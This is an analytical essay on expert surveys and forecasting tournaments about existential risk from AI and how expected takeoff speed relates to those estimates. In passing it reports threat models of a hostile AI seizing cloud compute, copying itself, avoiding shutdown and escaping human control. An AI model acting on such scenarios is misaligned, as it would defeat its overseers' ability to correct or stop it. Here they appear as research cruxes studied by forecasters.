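The surveys had a response rate of 10–15%, so people who already worry about AI could easily be overrepresented. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that this rate is normal for such a long mailing list and that the invitation doesn't mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which is a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who were AI safety researchers.

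Her best evidence comes from the people who had thought about the subject only a little or very little. Their median was also 5%, so committed AI safety researchers can't be responsible for that result. But the 5% may not be a real estimate, because someone who can't remember ever thinking about smarter-than-human machines may choose it only because it is a small round number.

AI Impacts argues that massive bias is unlikely, but a moderate bias would be enough to change the median. On the fourth question in 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If 48% of the people who didn't respond would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%.

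Some known biases point the other way. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher risk estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

The 2024 sample probably also underrepresents the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at the venues AI Impacts uses. Their staff may know more about how fast AI is improving, but they are hard to sample fairly. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction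 at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says that safety team members are overrepresented.

People who join groups because they care about AI risk give much higher estimates than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, organisers surveyed people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with a mean of 34% and a range of 5% to 95%. These people know the arguments well, but many chose their careers because they found the arguments convincing, so their median is weak evidence of what a neutral expert would conclude.

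*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an even higher figure, a mean of 50.5% among audience members who answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' first question before a Harvard event on the subject. The study notes that its audience was self-selected and that its question, unlike the original, described AI advances as "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank space. It also took place more than two years after the 2023 survey, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from who was asked.

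### Asking language models instead

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' first question to 241 large language models from 33 developers. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered. The models' median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of them gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of researchers who answered the same question in 2023 gave between 0% and 70%.

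Kauk doesn't treat the models' answers as independent judgments, so their close agreement may not be strong evidence for 10%. The models' training data probably included published expert surveys, and developers' alignment choices also affect how models answer. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

Averaging many sources can add little when their errors are correlated. Under a standard formula, if the errors of n sources have an average correlation of ρ, averaging them is only as good as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent sources. For example, with a correlation of 0.5, chosen only for illustration, 241 models are equivalent to about two independent ones.

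The models' median of 10% matches the researchers' median from the 2024 wave, but most of the models can't have learned the figure from that survey. Half of them came out before 5 March 2026, six months before AI Impacts published the result. They could have learned it from many other sources, since Ord and other well-known writers had used it for years.

Kauk also found that more expensive models gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so they might be better at judging what AI can do, or just better at reproducing what worried experts have written. Estimates from newer models varied less than those from older ones but weren't higher.

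### How fast researchers expect takeoff to be

AI Impacts measures takeoff from the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), its version of AGI. HLMI exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and respondents to the 2024 survey gave it the same chance by 2042.

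Three sets of questions then ask what would follow. The medians barely changed over the first three waves:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
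| The argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

The first two rows are the surveys' closest measures of takeoff speed. HLMI begins roughly where Davidson's takeoff period ends, and he expects significantly superhuman AI within another year. The median researcher sees only a 10% chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years of HLMI. If the probability rose steadily from 10% after two years to 60% after thirty, it would pass 50% after about 24 years. This estimate is rough because the two medians don't describe any one person's view, and "vastly better" may be a higher standard than Davidson's "significantly superhuman".

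The question format may also make researchers look more gradualist than they are. AI Impacts asked about takeoff by requesting probabilities at fixed times after HLMI. When it asked when HLMI would arrive, respondents who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put the 50% date 34 years away, while those who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away. If the same effect holds for takeoff, asking for the number of years until a 50% chance would produce much shorter takeoff estimates.

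Researchers consider dramatically faster technological progress more likely than vastly superhuman AI. That makes sense if huge numbers of AI systems could speed up research without being better than good human scientists, as in Davidson's calculation with 100 million copies.

The intelligence explosion question is harder to interpret. Respondents read an argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. They rate how likely the argument is to be broadly correct. Someone who accepts the reasoning but doubts that AI will ever do nearly all research and development could reasonably give a high or a low answer.

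*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and academia. They disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion is possible, when it might happen and how dangerous it would be.

In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of each input. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed it most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. That fits the view that a shortage of computing power would limit an intelligence explosion. But so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question. Most respondents also said progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time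 working in it than in the first.

Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier, but their median chance of a fast takeoff stayed the same. Davidson's model implies that people who come to expect AGI sooner should usually expect a shorter takeoff too, and researchers as a group didn't make that adjustment. Their median extinction estimates didn't change either. The earlier timelines had less effect on the takeoff and extinction answers than one might expect, though small changes may not show up in medians that are round numbers.

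### Which pace they would prefer

In 2023, AI Impacts also asked what pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Preferred pace | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| The same as now | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

About 38% preferred faster progress and 35% preferred slower. Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they did not have to consider whether a careful developer would fall behind its rivals. This makes the question closer to a causal one than most conditional forecasts are, because respondents had to imagine changing the pace without changing who was ahead.

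However, the question is about optimism rather than risk. A researcher could believe that faster progress makes extinction more likely and still prefer it because AI might help cure diseases. In the same survey, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Still, the preference for slower progress would probably have been stronger if most researchers had thought speed was a major cause of extinction risk.

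Opinion may have changed since then. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an online poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, in which almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, writes that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop that development. This is probably the same poll, with the higher figure including researchers who wanted to stop altogether. The Cybernews and AI Impacts surveys don't establish a trend, because they asked different questions and a sample of 103 has a margin of error of about ten points even if it was chosen at random.

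### Whether the same people expect speed and danger

The medians for speed and harm can't show how the two are linked. Suppose half of researchers think a fast takeoff is likely, and half put extinction risk at 20% while the rest put it at 2%. The medians would be the same whether the researchers who expect a fast takeoff were the ones who answered 20% or the ones who answered 2%.

The Cybernews poll combines the two subjects in one question. Playtech reports that 30.4% of respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. But these answers aren't probabilities, and a major risk needn't mean extinction. Respondents also understood self-improvement very differently, since 26.2% thought AI capable of it already existed.

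In results from the Summit on Existential Security, people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher existential risks. The correlation, which measures how closely two sets of answers move together on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.25, so differences in timelines account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.48 and zero. The result concerns when AGI arrives, so it doesn't show whether people who expect a faster takeoff are more worried.

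AI Impacts' data could provide a better answer to that question. In 2023, 280 to 300 people answered each of the speed questions, and nearly all of them also answered one about extinction. That is enough people to detect a correlation of about 0.12. The data and code are public, but AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* uses them to study expected dates rather than the link between speed and risk.

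Even a clear correlation between expecting a fast takeoff and giving a high extinction risk estimate could come from a confounder. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher risk estimates, and these people might also consider an intelligence explosion more likely. To learn whether researchers think speed itself adds to the risk, AI Impacts would have to ask each respondent to estimate the risk under both a fast and a slow takeoff.

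## Forecasting tournaments and structured disagreement

AI Impacts' respondents spend about 15 minutes on their answers and never have to defend them. The Forecasting Research Institute has run three projects in which far fewer people thought about AI risk for much longer, and in two of them participants also tried to change each other's minds, mostly without success. In one project, two groups still differed more than a hundredfold on the risk of existential catastrophe after eight weeks of argument. That gap is partly due to different expectations about how quickly the world will change once powerful AI exists, but none of the headline figures comes from a question about how long takeoff will last.

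### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The text of Hadshar's write-up lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but one of its tables includes AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so the two numbers are almost certainly swapped. The experts specialised in different risks, and the figures for AI experts come from only about 30 of them.

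Over four stages, participants refined their forecasts and written reasons with a team. The institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the best forecasters, so for dates after 2030 it used a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the other superforecasters and experts, and those whose predictions of others' forecasts came closest got the highest scores. Some evidence suggests that people who predict others' forecasts well are also more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether that holds over decades.

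The top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score, which measures how well someone predicts other people's forecasts, put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%, against 3% for all AI experts. These results would favour the lower estimates if reciprocal scoring identified good judges of the distant future. But superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who talk to each other a lot, so their high scores may reflect how well they know each other.

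These were the median probabilities for disasters caused by AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Global catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of extinction risk is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. The ratio for 2030 is not very meaningful, since few people can distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred-thousand risk. Still, the narrowing gap suggests that the groups disagree about when AI will become dangerous as well as whether it will.

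The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although participants could earn money for persuading others. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual. Several participants later complained that some teammates made little effort. One recalled a forecaster who estimated that fewer than 100 people would ever live in the future.

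The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten reported that the institute contacted a few forecasters again in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, and that most didn't want to change their answers.

### What participants wrote about speed

Each team summarised its members' arguments, several of which concerned a fast takeoff. One team described an intelligence explosion much like Good's. A member of another team guessed that 5 to 15 more orders of magnitude of computing power, or equally large improvements in algorithms, would let AI contribute enough to AI research to start a feedback loop. A third team pointed out that an AI could expand onto existing cloud computers, which is a version of the overhang argument.

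The teams also said that a fast takeoff would be dangerous because developers might get very few attempts at making a powerful system safe. They added that if someone unexpectedly produced AGI just by making a model four times as large, companies and society might not be ready, and people might act too slowly to regain control.

Hadshar lists no arguments against a sudden emergence of advanced AI. The sceptics mostly objected to other steps in the argument for extinction risk. They doubted that present methods would lead to AGI, and they thought it would be extremely hard to kill all but 5,000 people. Two million people live in the Sahara, for example, and an AI would have little reason to hunt down remote communities that posed no threat to it.

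One sceptical argument that depends on takeoff speed is that a hostile AI would first need control of chip supplies, mines and robot factories, and that several well-armed countries would try to stop it in the meantime. This is a good argument against a takeover that needs years of visible construction, but it is much weaker if AI can get through that stage in days. Someone who relies on it should therefore consider a fast takeoff more dangerous.

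AI experts gave a probability of AI-caused global catastrophe 5.6 times as high as the superforecasters' and a probability of extinction 7.9 times as high. Most of the gap on extinction therefore comes from disagreement about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, rather than whether anyone would survive it.

Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements, including how suddenly AGI would go from human to superhuman ability. The team summaries don't show how many people accepted each argument, so we can't tell from them whether those who expected a sudden takeoff also gave higher risk estimates.

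### Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070

The tournament itself had no conditional questions about AI extinction, but the follow-up survey did. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. With the deadline moved to 2200, the medians were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts.

The wording may have produced some of this increase. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, whereas the survey question was about human extinction and did not name a cause. The tournament medians for extinction by 2100 from any cause were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for domain experts, the same as the survey's conditional answers. If people took the survey question literally, assuming AGI may hardly have changed their estimates. Hadshar treats the answers as forecasts of AI extinction,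 which is probably how most people understood a question that began with AGI, but the matching figures make the fourfold increase less convincing.

Even taken at face value, the increase concerns when AGI arrives, not takeoff speed. Anyone who thinks extinction from AI requires AGI should raise their estimate of that risk on learning that AGI is coming, whatever takeoff speed they expect.

A forecaster who puts the risk at 1% if AGI arrives by 2070, and at 0.225% overall, can't consistently give AGI by 2070 more than a 22.5% chance, because a higher chance would push the overall risk above 0.225%. This limit is only approximate for the group, since the two medians may come from different people.

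Another version of the question was slightly more relevant to takeoff speed. It assumed "transformative AI" by 2070, meaning that world output in some year was more than 15% above its previous peak, about five times the present growth rate. Superforecasters again answered 1%, but the AI experts answered 3%, half their answer for AGI. These answers don't suggest that forecasters associated explosive growth with extra danger, though there were only 23 experts and one year of rapid growth doesn't require a fast takeoff.

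### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the two sides had failed to agree because they hadn't engaged seriously with each other. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with 22 people whose views were far apart. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and by people in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

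The groups forecast existential catastrophe, which the study defined more narrowly than Ord does. It counted only human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or annual world output below $1 trillion. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive and well fed would not count.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the project, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Members of each group could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap well. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had become more attentive to AI risk after GPT-4.

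Rosenberg and colleagues asked both sides to look for cruxes (questions whose answers would change people's estimates) that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find AI with dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more concerned. The concerned group would be less worried if several more years of progress produced no such abilities.

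Yet for a typical pair with one person from each side, learning the answer would, in expectation, narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were even weaker cruxes. Knowing how far AI had advanced by 2030 would therefore probably do little to bring the groups together. This evidence is about the pace of progress and doesn't show what the groups would think after seeing a fast takeoff.

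They agreed much more about the distant future.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes a severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |

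The severe harms in the third row are extinction, a halving of the population or very low human wellbeing.

The sceptics think powerful AI is 90% likely to exist by 2100, so their low estimate for that year can't come mainly from doubting that it will. But they expect AI to take centuries longer to become the main force in the world. This is close to a disagreement about takeoff speed, though the question is about power as well as ability, and slow adoption or successful human control could also delay the date. Some sceptics argued that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

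A rough calculation suggests that expecting slow change explains part of why the sceptics' forecast is as low as 0.12%. If they spread their 30% evenly over 1,000 years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, a reduction by a factor of 13. The 0.12% is lower by another factor of 19, which must have other causes. One is that the 30% includes harms far short of an existential catastrophe. Another could be that sceptics expect the early decades to be safer than the later ones, which would also be an effect of expecting slow change.

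Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the two groups reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group began with cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out, as many large mammals did when humans spread. If humanity's prospects are bad as soon as AI is much more capable than people, it doesn't matter very much how quickly AI reaches that level.

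The sceptics therefore seem to have more reason than the concerned group to change their estimates after a fast takeoff. But that might not close the gap, because the two groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Of these, society's response depends most clearly on takeoff speed. The medians don't show what risk the sceptics would give if they expected AI to displace people by 2045, and that estimate would be much more useful here than another one for 2100.

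### Which questions would change a forecast

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find better cruxes by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person which events would substantially change their probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. They then measured how much a forecaster could expect to learn from the answer to each question.

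A useful question must have an answer that would change the forecast, and that answer must be reasonably likely. McCaslin and colleagues combine the two in a measure called value of information. Let U be extinction from AI and C the event in the question. Then

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

where D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how far a forecast moves when it changes from q to p. They divide the result by the value of learning for certain whether U will happen. A question scores 100% if it settles the matter and 0% if its answer would change nothing.

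For example, suppose a person puts the risk at 25%, and a reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and otherwise it rises to 29.7%. The question scores about 5%, and few questions in the study scored higher.

Eight superforecasters who had taken part in the eight-week project rated 15 questions. Eleven concerned experts rated random selections from 13 of these. The table shows the average scores for three questions that at least one group rated highly, followed by the three most closely related to takeoff speed.

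| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI shuts many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
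| By 2050, AI does top executives' jobs, or research productivity is above its 1930 level | 0.26% | 1.12% |
| AI matches graduate students in a broad test before 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

None of the 15 questions is about how long AI will take to get from one capability level to another. The revenue question is about commercial growth, and the graduate student question is about when AI will reach a single level. The research productivity question comes closer because productivity would rise sharply in an intelligence explosion, but the question also counts AI that merely replaces an executive.

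Some interviewees suggested better indicators of speed. One was world output growing by more than 70% in three years, or about 19% a year, the growth rate in Christiano's slow takeoff. Another was a hundredfold increase within a year in the combined power of the ten fastest supercomputers. Neither was among the questions participants rated in detail.

Their absence is only weak evidence that speed doesn't matter, because the initial screening was unreliable. Superforecasters spent about a minute on each question during screening, and all who rated the revenue question scored it zero. When they later spent about 20 minutes on it, it ranked second among the questions for 2030.

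By the same formula, a direct question about takeoff speed could be more informative than the study's questions for people who think speed affects risk. With Anna's invented risks of 20% for a fast takeoff and 5% for a slow one, and a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, learning the speed would score about 8%, higher than any question the superforecasters rated. With Carla's risks of 60% and 10%, and even odds of a fast takeoff, it would score about 23%.

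The superforecasters mostly preferred questions about visible harm, including severe warning events, which might come too late to be useful in a fast takeoff. The experts placed more value on questions about whether developers had managed to align AI.

With so few raters, even this contrast may be due to chance, and the differences between individual questions' scores were not statistically significant. The 3.55% in the table comes largely from one superforecaster, who gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised their extinction estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

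### How accurate the forecasters have been

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more.

Three of the questions were about scores on standard AI tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and domain experts had given it 8.6%. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

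On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four results, so they are far from independent. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but a factor much closer to the two to four from a single question would be more reasonable.

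Both groups were too optimistic about some technologies, so they did not simply expect too little from technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple methods, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Such questions favour these simple methods, and would also favour someone who assumes that the world changes slowly,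 at least until something like a takeoff begins.

The review also tested whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower risk estimates for 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The superforecasters' record on these questions is therefore not a good reason to prefer their 0.38% to the experts' 3%, and the experts' better record on AI is not enough to decide between the two estimates either. The accuracy scores combined AI with subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence of whether people who foresaw AI progress were also more worried about AI.

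Forecasters who underestimated progress on AI tests have reason to expect AGI sooner, but how much that should raise their extinction forecasts depends on their other beliefs. Even if superforecasters became certain of AGI by 2070, their own answers would imply an extinction risk of only about 1%, well below the experts' 3%. To forecast a higher risk, they would have to change their minds about what happens after AGI arrives, and none of the 38 questions tested that.

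More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute can then check accuracy over eight years instead of three. But unless a takeoff has begun by 2030, the results will still show only how well forecasters predicted the period before one.

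## Forecasts that assume slow or rapid AI progress

Most forecasters give a single probability of an AI catastrophe, so readers have to guess how it would change if AI advanced faster. The main exception is LEAP, a recurring expert panel. In its ninth survey, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the risk of a global catastrophe under both slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert's estimate was five times as high under rapid progress. This is probably the most direct evidence that experts associate faster progress with greater risk, but "rapid" here describes what AI can do by the end of 2030, not how long a takeoff lasts.

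### The panel and its scenarios

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, which began in June 2025 with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The experts include 68 economists and 76 people from the AI industry, about a quarter of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In the first three surveys, experts explained their answers in writing and spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, about three times as long as AI Impacts' respondents take but far less than people spent on the eight-week project.

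The institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so changes in the answers are less likely to come from changes in who responds, though some experts do drop out. The February 2026 survey had 231 respondents.

The three scenarios cover research, software, creative work and robotics. Karger and colleagues summarise them like this:

| By the end of 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
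| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated laboratories quickly improve solar cells | AI does years of research in months or days |
| Freelance software work | Half of the jobs that take a person a day | Nearly all jobs that take five days | Better than every freelance engineer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as quickly as people | Help in any home or factory |

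AI is "a capable assisting technology" in the slow scenario and surpasses people at most tasks in the rapid one. AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person.

Respondents choose the scenario that fits best overall, so the slow and rapid scenarios cover more than their descriptions suggest. "Slow" includes a world where AI stops improving tomorrow. "Rapid" includes both AI that slightly outperforms people and then levels off, and AI that reaches superintelligence within weeks. Anyone studying takeoff speed would want to separate these two rapid cases.

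### The catastrophe forecasts

The outcome in Wave 9 was a global catastrophe directly caused by AI, with the same death toll as in the 2022 tournament's definition. These are the median expert's probabilities, with the ratio between them:

| AI causes a global catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

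As in the tournament, the ratio for 2030 is the least reliable.

In the rapid scenario, the risk grows by four percentage points in the 20 years after 2030 and by another five in the following 50 years. The median expert therefore doesn't seem to expect superhuman AI to kill a large share of humanity soon after it appears. Someone like Yudkowsky, who expects extinction to come suddenly, would put nearly all of the risk in the first few years.

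Forecasters shared a worry about having less time to adapt but disagreed about how bad a disaster would get. Some expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity had died.

The panel considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035, which implies a roughly one in three chance of one by then.

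It is less clear whether people would treat such an event as a warning. Forecasters most often expected these events to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A government might respond to a failed power grid with better rules for power grids, without seeing it as a reason to slow the development of more powerful AI.

### What the fivefold gap measures

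The forecasts in the table include catastrophes that fall short of extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' forecast for global catastrophe was four times their forecast for extinction. If the same ratio held here, the 2% and 10% would imply extinction risks of 0.5% and 2.5%. But the ratio could easily differ between the scenarios, since a more powerful AI might be more likely to kill the survivors.

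Takeoff could be fast or slow whether AI progress by 2030 is slow or rapid, so forecasts that assume one pace of progress could make the link between takeoff speed and risk look weaker than it is. Anna, from the earlier examples, puts the risk at 20% for a fast takeoff and 5% for a slow one. Suppose she thinks a fast takeoff occurs in half of the rapid-progress futures and a quarter of the slow-progress ones. She would then tell the panel that the risk is 12.5% for rapid progress and 8.75% for slow progress. The first figure is only about 1.4 times the second, even though she considers a fast takeoff four times as dangerous as a slow one.

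The experts may not have had much of a takeoff in mind. In February 2026, the panel forecast US economic growth under the same scenarios. Karger and colleagues report that, even assuming rapid progress by 2030, the median expert expected growth of 5% a year in the late 2040s. The typical expert gave only a 10% chance of growth above 8.6%. Christiano's slow takeoff implies growth of about 19%, though his figure is for the whole world. So even when most experts assume AI that beats people at most tasks by 2030, they don't expect the economic upheaval that Christiano expects from a gradual takeoff. Much of their 10% risk may come from unlikely futures with explosive growth, but the medians can't show that.

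Some of the gap could come from exposure, the number of years people live with powerful AI before 2100. In the rapid scenario, that is about 70 years. If powerful AI carries the same risk each year however quickly it arrived, a 10% risk over 70 years is about 0.15% a year, and at that rate it takes just over 13 years to reach 2%. Exposure alone would therefore explain the gap only if powerful AI arrived around 2087 in the slow scenario. That seems too late, since the panel's median date for AGI across all scenarios is 2050. The experts must also think that a slower arrival is safer, or that slow progress by 2030 suggests such AI may not arrive this century.

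The gap isn't a reliable estimate of what slowing AI down would achieve either, because of possible confounders. Karger and colleagues give the same caution about their comparison of employment under the scenarios.

A condition based on acceleration would be a closer match for takeoff speed. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), experts gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Experts and superforecasters also agreed that a large acceleration in the supply of physical computing power was unlikely, so most of the speed-up would have to come from better software. The next step would be to ask the same people how likely a catastrophe is with and without this acceleration.

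### AI's share of catastrophic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about global catastrophes from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 15%, compared with 10% for catastrophes caused by AI. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk in each person's forecasts, and the median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

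Experts seem to expect non-AI risks to be about the same size whether AI progress is slow or rapid. If AI's 2% under slow progress is 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%, which leaves 4.7% for everything else, compared with 5% under rapid progress. Nearly all of the extra risk in the rapid scenario therefore seems to come from catastrophes that experts attribute to AI, though this is only a rough check because it combines medians that may come from different people.

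Part of the disagreement about AI's share is about classification. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others thought the main non-AI threats were substantial on their own. Two people could expect the same disasters and still report different shares if only one of them attributed to AI a war that it helped start.

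### Combining the scenarios

To combine the conditional risks into a single figure, a forecaster also needs the probability of each scenario. The panel's first survey is the obvious source of these weights. Its average answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, which leaves 49% for the moderate scenario. The calculation also needs a risk for that scenario, which presumably lies somewhere between 2% and 10%. At the two extremes, the risk of a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 is

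0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 2% + 0.23 × 10% = 3.8%

0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 10% + 0.23 × 10% = 7.8%

The result depends more on the risk in the moderate scenario than on the chance of rapid progress. Raising the moderate risk from its lowest to its highest value adds about four percentage points, while shifting ten points of probability from slow to rapid progress adds only 0.8.

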